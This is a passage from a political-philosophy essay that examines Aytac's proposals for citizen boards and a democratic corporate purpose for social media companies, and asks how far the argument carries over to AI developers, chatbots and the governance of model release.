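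Another objection comes from the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who argues that mini-publics should not make policy because the rest of the population can't hold them accountable through elections. Aytac answers that his boards would take power from companies, which are even less accountable, and not from elected bodies. He adds that the boards' agendas would reflect public hearings, and that the boards would offset the influence of wealth elsewhere in politics.

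This answer is convincing against the status quo but less so against an elected legislature or an independent regulator, which could take over the same powers. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but in a country of 50 million adults, five boards would recruit 85 new members a year, so only about one person in 10,000 would ever serve. Everyone else would depend on hearings, public reasons and narrow grounds for appeal. Pettit's contestatory democracy values such channels, and they are more than platform users have now. Lafont herself has since proposed citizens' assemblies as a remedy for the harms of social media.

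*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring democratic publics than to mini-publics, assemblies that meet for a while and disband. Aytac's proceedings partly address this concern because they bring existing movements into the board's work.

### Changing what the company is for

Even if a citizen board kept vetoing algorithms, the company's directors could keep looking for the most profitable design the board would accept. In 2025 Aytac addressed the directors' aims by proposing that the law give dominant social media companies a democratic purpose: "to create and maintain a free, egalitarian, and democratic public sphere". Smaller companies would be exempt.

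Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. By convention they owe these duties to shareholders, who in many countries can elect directors and sue them. Under Aytac's reform, directors would owe them to the corporation itself, understood through its democratic purpose. Profit would matter only as a means to that purpose. Directors could choose a feed with more varied viewpoints even if it earned less money and shareholders objected, and no amount of profit would justify serious damage to public debate.

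Defenders of shareholder primacy hold that a corporation exists to make money for its shareholders. Aytac replies that legal scholars disagree about this doctrine and that courts don't always follow it. Corporations also get privileges such as limited liability from the state, which has historically granted them in return for public benefits and can revise the terms. This answers the claim that a company can't have a public purpose, but leaves open what to do about people who bought shares under the old terms. Neither paper discusses compensating them.

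### The economists' argument, turned round

To justify having citizens enforce the purpose, Aytac adapts agency theory, which economists have used to defend shareholder control. The theory treats directors as agents who act for a principal. Employees, suppliers and lenders have contracts that fix what the company owes them. Shareholders receive whatever is left, so they bear the risk that the company does badly. According to the theory, this gives them the best reason to monitor the directors, so they should have control.

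Aytac argues that if the company's purpose is a democratic public sphere, the main risk is political and citizens bear it. When the company fails at that purpose, they face manipulation and disinformation without the financial rewards that might compensate shareholders or employees. They can't protect themselves by contract, because nobody can measure the quality of a public sphere precisely enough to write it into one. He therefore calls citizens a "quasi-principal", acting on behalf of the true principal, which is the corporation's purpose. Their representatives might have the exclusive right to sue directors who depart from the purpose, or they might appoint more directors than any other group. He doesn't settle on one design, but favours bodies whose members are drawn by lot.

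One weakness of the analogy is that an investor who owns a tenth of a company gains a great deal by watching its directors, whereas each citizen gains only a little from a better public debate and can leave the watching to others. Small shareholders have the same problem. Paying 51 people to do the watching would help, but their motive would then come more from the job than from the risk they bear. Shareholders can also judge directors by a single number, while citizens disagree about what a good public sphere looks like.

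The argument also shows only who should enforce a democratic purpose. To show that the company should have one, Aytac relies on a separate principle, that institutions performing public functions should have public purposes. He argues that without such a purpose, people have no standard by which to hold these institutions accountable.

### A purpose or a limit?

A milder reform would let companies pursue profit as long as they didn't harm democracy. Aytac gives three reasons for going further. First, a numerical threshold would require a measure of democratic quality, and none exists. Second, a rule stated in words would be too easy to satisfy, because showing that a policy is compatible with democracy is much easier than showing that democracy requires it. Third, a company that had met the minimum would have no reason to invent anything better, so the public would never learn what improvements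 were possible.

The second reason conflicts with another part of the proposal. Aytac doesn't want social media to be only about politics, so he interprets the purpose broadly enough to protect hobbies, art and experiments in living. Democracy hardly requires a better recipe-sharing feature, for example, but if directors may justify one because it adds to a free and varied public life, they can justify many profitable features in the same way.

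Aytac also uses the democratic corporate purpose to amend platform socialism. This is the political theorist James Muldoon's plan for social ownership of digital assets, workplace democracy, and governance by everyone a platform affects. Aytac shares many of these aims but worries that the groups in charge would pursue their own interests. Employees might want the most profitable product and users the most entertaining one, and together they could vote for a platform that is bad for public debate. Even citizens' representatives might think like consumers. A common purpose would require each group to justify its demands by a standard other than its own interests. Aytac admits that the groups would interpret the standard to suit themselves, and expects it to rule out only the most blatantly self-interested demands.

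### Is the purpose too vague?

The phrase "free, egalitarian and democratic" is vague enough to support opposing policies. It could justify requiring real names, which might make people more accountable, or allowing anonymity, which might let more of them speak. Aytac regards this vagueness as an advantage because a narrow purpose would write one contested idea of democracy into law. He says the purpose still excludes some positions, such as a company's claim that it isn't responsible for what happens on its platform.

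A vague purpose is harder to defend once judges have to apply it. In 2024 Aytac proposed barring courts from deciding whether a citizen board's decision was good for democracy. In 2025 he proposed letting citizens' representatives take directors to court for abusing the purpose, and a judge could hardly rule on that without deciding what a democratic public sphere requires. The 2025 proposal would therefore give courts some of the authority that the 2024 proposal withheld.

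Patberg (2025) argues in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* that reformers "put the cart before the horse" when they redesign platforms before settling what the platforms are for. Social media can inform people, host deliberation, support activism, register votes or tell governments what the public wants, and these uses call for different institutions. For example, light regulation of private companies might be enough for reliable information, but activists may need platforms that neither a company nor the state runs. Patberg thinks social media should mainly help people outside the political system force their concerns onto the agenda of those inside it.

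Aytac's democratic purpose is only a general answer to Patberg's question. In the tenants' case, Patberg's aim would strongly favour petition links, since petitions are one way for outsiders to reach parliament. Under Aytac's purpose, the board would decide how to weigh mobilisation against a more readable feed. That is fairer to people who reject Patberg's priorities, but the result depends more on which 51 people are serving.

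### Paying for it and passing it

A company that no longer seeks profit for its own sake will have trouble selling shares. Aytac accepts this and proposes that such companies borrow instead, with help such as subsidised interest rates. He cites research that expanding credit markets encourages incremental innovation, especially in large, mature firms, but the same research finds that it harms more substantive innovation. This is a problem for him because he prefers a democratic purpose to a limit partly on the grounds that companies would invent new democratic features.

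Aytac counts on passing the reform during a "window of opportunity", such as a scandal or crisis, when public anger outweighs companies' lobbying of the legislature. After the window closes, policy drift sets in, meaning that a policy stops working because nobody updates it as circumstances change. Regulation is vulnerable to this because it needs constant updating from outside the company, whereas a company with a new purpose and new people in charge would keep adapting by itself.

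This is a good reply to the danger of neglect, but it is weaker against deliberate repeal, since a later legislature could cut the subsidies, shrink the boards or restore the old duties to shareholders. Citizens who value their boards might resist, but Aytac would then be relying on the public attention that he expects to fade.

### Which public decides?

Aytac has changed his mind about who should exercise this control. In a note to the 2022 paper, he leaned towards a platform's users in each country, reasoning that anyone else who wanted a say could sign up. In later papers he gives control to all citizens, because a platform's effect on public debate reaches people who never use it. The philosopher Stahl supports the later view in *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*, arguing that private control of the main channels of debate dominates the democratic public as a whole, including non-users,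 so cooperatives of users would not be enough. He would model the new institutions on Europe's public broadcasters, independent of the state but open to challenge by citizens.

Other proposals leave decisions to users. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests that users vote daily on what a feed should temporarily favour, such as local news. Far more people could take part than on a board of 51, but they would vote without hearing evidence, and non-users would have no say.

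Oldenbourg (2024), in *Grenzen digitaler Demoi* ("Boundaries of digital publics"), divides democratic control of platforms between citizens and users. He starts from the principle that people should control the power they are subject to, which is narrower than giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it. The citizens of each state set general rules, such as the limits of free speech, and can break companies up. Within those rules, elected representatives of users share control of the company with employees and investors. He leaves the design of feeds largely to users because it shapes how they live, and he thinks a state that banned platforms designed to capture attention would impose one idea of the good life on everyone. Users could also be represented across borders, including those who live under dictatorships.

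Aytac's national boards would give those people nothing. Stahl argues in *Transnational Digital Domination and Transnational Platform Democratization* that national regulation is inadequate because platform power crosses legal borders. He wants democracies to invest in collectively controlled alternative platforms. Gowder (2023) proposes in *Platform Democracy Now!* several layers of councils to make rules and judge disputes across the platform economy.

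National boards are workable for ranking, since a platform can order feeds differently in the Netherlands and in Brazil. A democratic purpose is harder to divide by country, because a company has one set of directors, whose duties generally depend on the law where it is incorporated. Meta is incorporated in the US state of Delaware. Dutch citizens could freeze an algorithm in their own country, but they would have to rely on American lawmakers to change the company's purpose, and those lawmakers might well define it as a healthy public sphere for Americans.

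## What the argument implies for companies that develop AI

Aytac has not applied his argument to the companies that build AI models. His 2024 paper covers only the sorting and recommendation algorithms of the largest social networks and search engines. He calls algorithms a "test case" that could lead to a network of boards for other functions of the digital public sphere. That network would still govern public communication, not AI in general. However, he defines the digital public sphere to include any technology that spreads information on a mass scale, which could cover chatbots. His 2026 CV lists no published or unfinished work on AI developers.

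The closest he has come is "Worker Agency in the Digital Age", a short essay he wrote with four other philosophers for the United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*. It examines how digital technology affects people's ability to control their work, recognise it as their own, keep up relationships with colleagues, and understand what they are doing. In one example, staff at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin resented losing decisions about foster care to an algorithm that ignored childhood trauma. The essay recommends guidelines that would let employees get an explanation of automated decisions and contest them. It also recommends making it easier for workers to organise, and giving their representatives a part in designing the systems and in company decisions.

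These recommendations are for workplaces that use the technology. The essay doesn't discuss the companies that develop AI or mention domination or citizen boards. Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, is less hopeful about giving workers a voice, because AI systems that manage staff can also weaken collective bargaining. Neither work settles what citizens in general may demand of an AI developer. To find out whether Aytac's argument supports such demands, one has to test its premises on companies he didn't write about.

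### Chatbots and AI search

The argument applies best to AI that shapes public information. Someone who searched online for what a rent bill would do used to get a page of links, but now may get a paragraph written by a model. The company behind the model influences which arguments and groups the paragraph mentions and how confident it sounds. The 2024 paper already covers Google's search engine, so its argument needs little extension to apply to the answers Google generates.

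Aytac observes that most citizens can't tell whether a ranking puts them at a disadvantage, because they don't know what other rankings would have shown them. Chatbots make this worse because their answers are private, so users don't see what other users are told. When a platform deletes a post, the author and her followers may at least notice.

It is less clear that citizens need chatbots in the way Aytac thinks they need social media. In a survey of 21 countries for the UNDP report, about a fifth of respondents used AI, and about two thirds of respondents outside the most developed countries expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. People may come to depend on AI for these purposes without depending on it politically, because a chatbot can help a campaigner draft a leaflet but doesn't give her an audience.

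Chatbots are also easier to leave than social networks. In another essay in the UNDP report, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment with US college students who used Instagram or TikTok. The students wanted about $50 to give up either app for four weeks if they had to do it alone. Yet 46% of active Instagram users and 60% of active TikTok users would have paid to have their own and other participants' accounts switched off together. The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which helped them rule out a general dislike of big technology companies as the explanation. Like a navigation app, a chatbot works just as well if none of your friends use it. Someone who switches may lose her stored conversations and have to reconnect her email, but she keeps her audience. She can also choose an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters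 for anyone to download and run.

Without network effects, Aytac loses one of his two answers to the objection about press barons. Public money could fund a rival chatbot, as it could a rival newspaper, although the most capable models are extremely expensive to train. This barrier to entry fits Hoeksema's argument about structures better than Aytac's, because users could leave any particular developer and still depend on the few that remain.

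The premise that people can't easily leave is more plausible for those whom chatbots describe than for those who use them. A tenants' federation can't withdraw from a chatbot's answer about the rent bill, because it never signed up to appear there. If most voters learn about the bill from three or four chatbots, the federation depends on how those chatbots present it, even if each voter can easily switch between them. News editors were in a similar position when they had to guess what Facebook's and Google's algorithms would favour.

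AI companies can also interfere with citizens directly. *Digital Domination: A Case for Republican Liberty in Artificial Intelligence* (Hamilton 2025) describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. Hamilton accepts that this may seem reasonable, but objects that a company took a potential candidate off the ballot. By Aytac's definition, OpenAI made a political option harder to pursue without being answerable to Miller or the voters. But Miller could have tried to rebuild his candidate on another company's model, whereas an activist banned from Facebook can't move her followers to another platform.

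### The power to build models

Developers also decide which models to train, how fast to proceed, what to test and whether to release the result. These decisions may have far greater consequences than how a chatbot describes a rent bill, but they involve a different kind of power.

Suppose a company stores explosives beside a town. The residents have a strong claim to a say in this, because an accident could kill them. But storing explosives gives the company no control over how they argue, organise or vote. A developer whose model could help criminals attack hospitals is in much the same position. A republican might still say that the company dominates the residents, since it can expose them to danger as it pleases. That would be private domination, which Pettit says the state should protect people from. Aytac bypasses the state on the grounds that politicians shouldn't run the forum where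 citizens hold them to account. That reason doesn't apply to explosives, or to tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

The two kinds of power overlap when governments rely on AI companies. Aytac's 2025 paper mentions concerns that public authorities' reliance on Big Tech services gives the companies undue influence over policy. If ministries can't function without one developer's models, that developer gains leverage over the state, which weakens citizens' control of it. In Aytac's slavery analogy, though, the developer is closer to someone who persuades the master than to a second master.

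Aytac's institutions would also need changes before they could govern model development. A board can reverse a change to a ranking, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Wider access to a model also doesn't give people control over the decision to release it. When Stability AI made its image generator Stable Diffusion freely available, it described its aim as democratising AI. Many more people could then use and adapt the system, but one company had decided on everyone's behalf to release a tool that could make fake pictures of real people.

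National boards would also have limited power over AI developers. A Dutch board could keep a model off the Dutch market, but it couldn't stop a company in California from training it. A general-purpose model answers questions about elections, writes software and gives medical advice, so a single board would face the mixture of subjects that Aytac wanted to spare board members. A board that dealt only with how chatbots handle political information would be closer to his design.

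### How current governance compares

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was that their own staff and outside experts would test new models for security risks before release. In Aytac's terms this is mostly self-governance, because the companies choose who checks them and the commitments last only as long as executives choose to honour them. The president may put pressure on a company that breaks its promise, but citizens have no part in the arrangement.

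The EU's AI Act is binding, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a report in The Next Web that month. No company executive can cancel this oversight, so it avoids Aytac's main objection to self-governance. His complaints about slow rules and company discretion could still apply, since developers know their models better than officials do. His fear that politicians would control their critics' visibility is a weak objection to safety tests, but it would be much stronger if officials used the same powers to correct what chatbots say about the government.

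Some AI companies have adopted a public purpose, as Aytac wants social media companies to do. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, and in October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as one, under a non-profit foundation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Aytac's reform would go further by always putting a democratic purpose above profit. It would also give citizens' representatives the right to sue, whereas Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance these interests.

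Aytac also objects to letting founders alone choose a company's purpose. He argues that once a company has grown and affects many people, excluding those people from any revision of its purpose is like forbidding later generations to amend a constitution. He adds that a new purpose would be "toothless" if shareholders kept their power to elect and discipline directors.

Anthropic has tried to reduce that power. In 2023 it announced a trust whose members own no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors. This protects the company's purpose from investors, but Aytac considers even a truly independent board undesirable, because people can reasonably disagree about what a purpose requires. In his example, the directors of Novo Nordisk, a drug company that aims to help people with type 2 diabetes, might have to choose between a risky investment in a highly effective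 drug and a safer investment in a modestly effective one. Aytac doubts that they are more entitled to make that choice than the patients. An AI company committed to safe and beneficial technology faces similar choices, such as whether to release a model that could speed up medical research or spend another six months testing it.

AI companies have sometimes asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. That year, OpenAI also funded ten teams to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. These projects showed that large groups can contribute to such rules. But the companies chose what to ask and what to do with the answers, so participants could influence the rules but not decide them.

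### A different republican remedy

Hamilton also starts from Pettit's idea of freedom but proposes different institutions. He argues that algorithms dominate people in their private lives as well as in politics. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nobody interferes with him, but he changes his behaviour to suit a power he can't control, like a slave who flatters his master. Most of Hamilton's evidence comes from advertising and social media, so his case against developers of language models depends largely on the Miller episode.

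He also discusses a republican argument for AI. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram hold that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less room for prejudice or bad moods. Hamilton points out that they require citizens to be able to challenge the results, since otherwise the system may simply carry out its creators' wishes. On that view, the people to hold to account are those who build and run the system, which matches Aytac's focus on identifiable agents.

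Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and let users override them easily. More importantly, he wants the people's representatives to regulate AI, citizens to be able to contest its decisions, and supranational bodies like the EU to deal with companies that no single state can control. Aytac trusts elected politicians and individual choice less, and the boards he proposes would operate only within individual countries.

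Each remedy suits a different part of the problem. Hamilton's supranational institutions could do more than a Dutch citizen board about a dangerous model trained abroad. But his user controls would do little for the tenants' federation, because letting a voter adjust her own chatbot gives the federation no say in what other voters read.

### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that this demand rests on weak grounds and that meeting it would duplicate existing institutions. In his view, participation also takes resources, which can create new injustices, and can be morally short-sighted. He considers it the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand. He would rather make the existing administrative and executive parts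 of government more democratic. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* places him among those who would leave the task to existing political institutions.

This critique applies less to Aytac than to someone who wants public participation in every AI project. He asks for binding control over a few companies because they have concentrated power over public debate, and he would pay a small group of people to exercise that control. He can also deny that his boards would duplicate existing institutions, since he thinks no government should do the boards' job. That reply fails for model safety, where he has given no reason to keep governments out. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They regard eight arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, while accepting that democratisation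 may have drawbacks.

A practical objection to democratic control is that not even experts can fully explain the most advanced algorithms. Aytac replies that choosing between an effective system and an understandable one is a political decision. A board could limit how complex a system may be. That is plausible for a social media feed, which can use a simpler ranking. But nobody can fully explain how large language models produce their answers, so a strict limit might rule out the whole product, while a loose one would change little.

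Aytac also replies that citizens can judge a system by its results. This is promising for chatbots, because a board could put the same political questions to every model and compare the answers. But simple tests can miss subtler bias, such as linking women's names with the home. The UNDP report notes that such bias often remains as models get larger, even though openly prejudiced output declines. The method is much weaker for severe risks. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster, its ordinary results will look fine until the disaster happens. Citizens would have to judge experts' forecasts instead, and adversarial proceedings could help them do so only if critics had enough access to the model to test the company's claims.

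That access raises the problem of secrecy. Aytac places his boards inside companies partly to stop executives from hiding behind confidentiality, and partly because outside overseers react too late when technology changes quickly. A board with inside access could examine a dangerous model before release. But his design also relies on public hearings, press coverage and open scrutiny of the projects a board commissions. If a developer discovers that its model can break into power stations, a public hearing on the details could help attackers. The board could meet in private, as some courts do, but this would make it harder for the public to hold the board to account, and Aytac relies on that accountability when he defends the use of unelected citizens against Lafont's criticism. Emergencies are easier to handle, because the board could set rules in advance, let engineers shut a system down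 within minutes, and review their decision afterwards.

Democratic control would not by itself make an AI system safe. Aytac says his boards wouldn't automatically produce better algorithms, and that the main improvement is in how decisions are made. Fifty-one well-informed citizens could vote to release a risky model in the hope that it would help discover medicines, and people in other countries would share the danger without a vote. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might therefore prefer a cautious company to a bold citizen board. A republican would answer that a cautious company, like a kindly master, still has unchecked power over others, and that its next chief executive may be less cautious.
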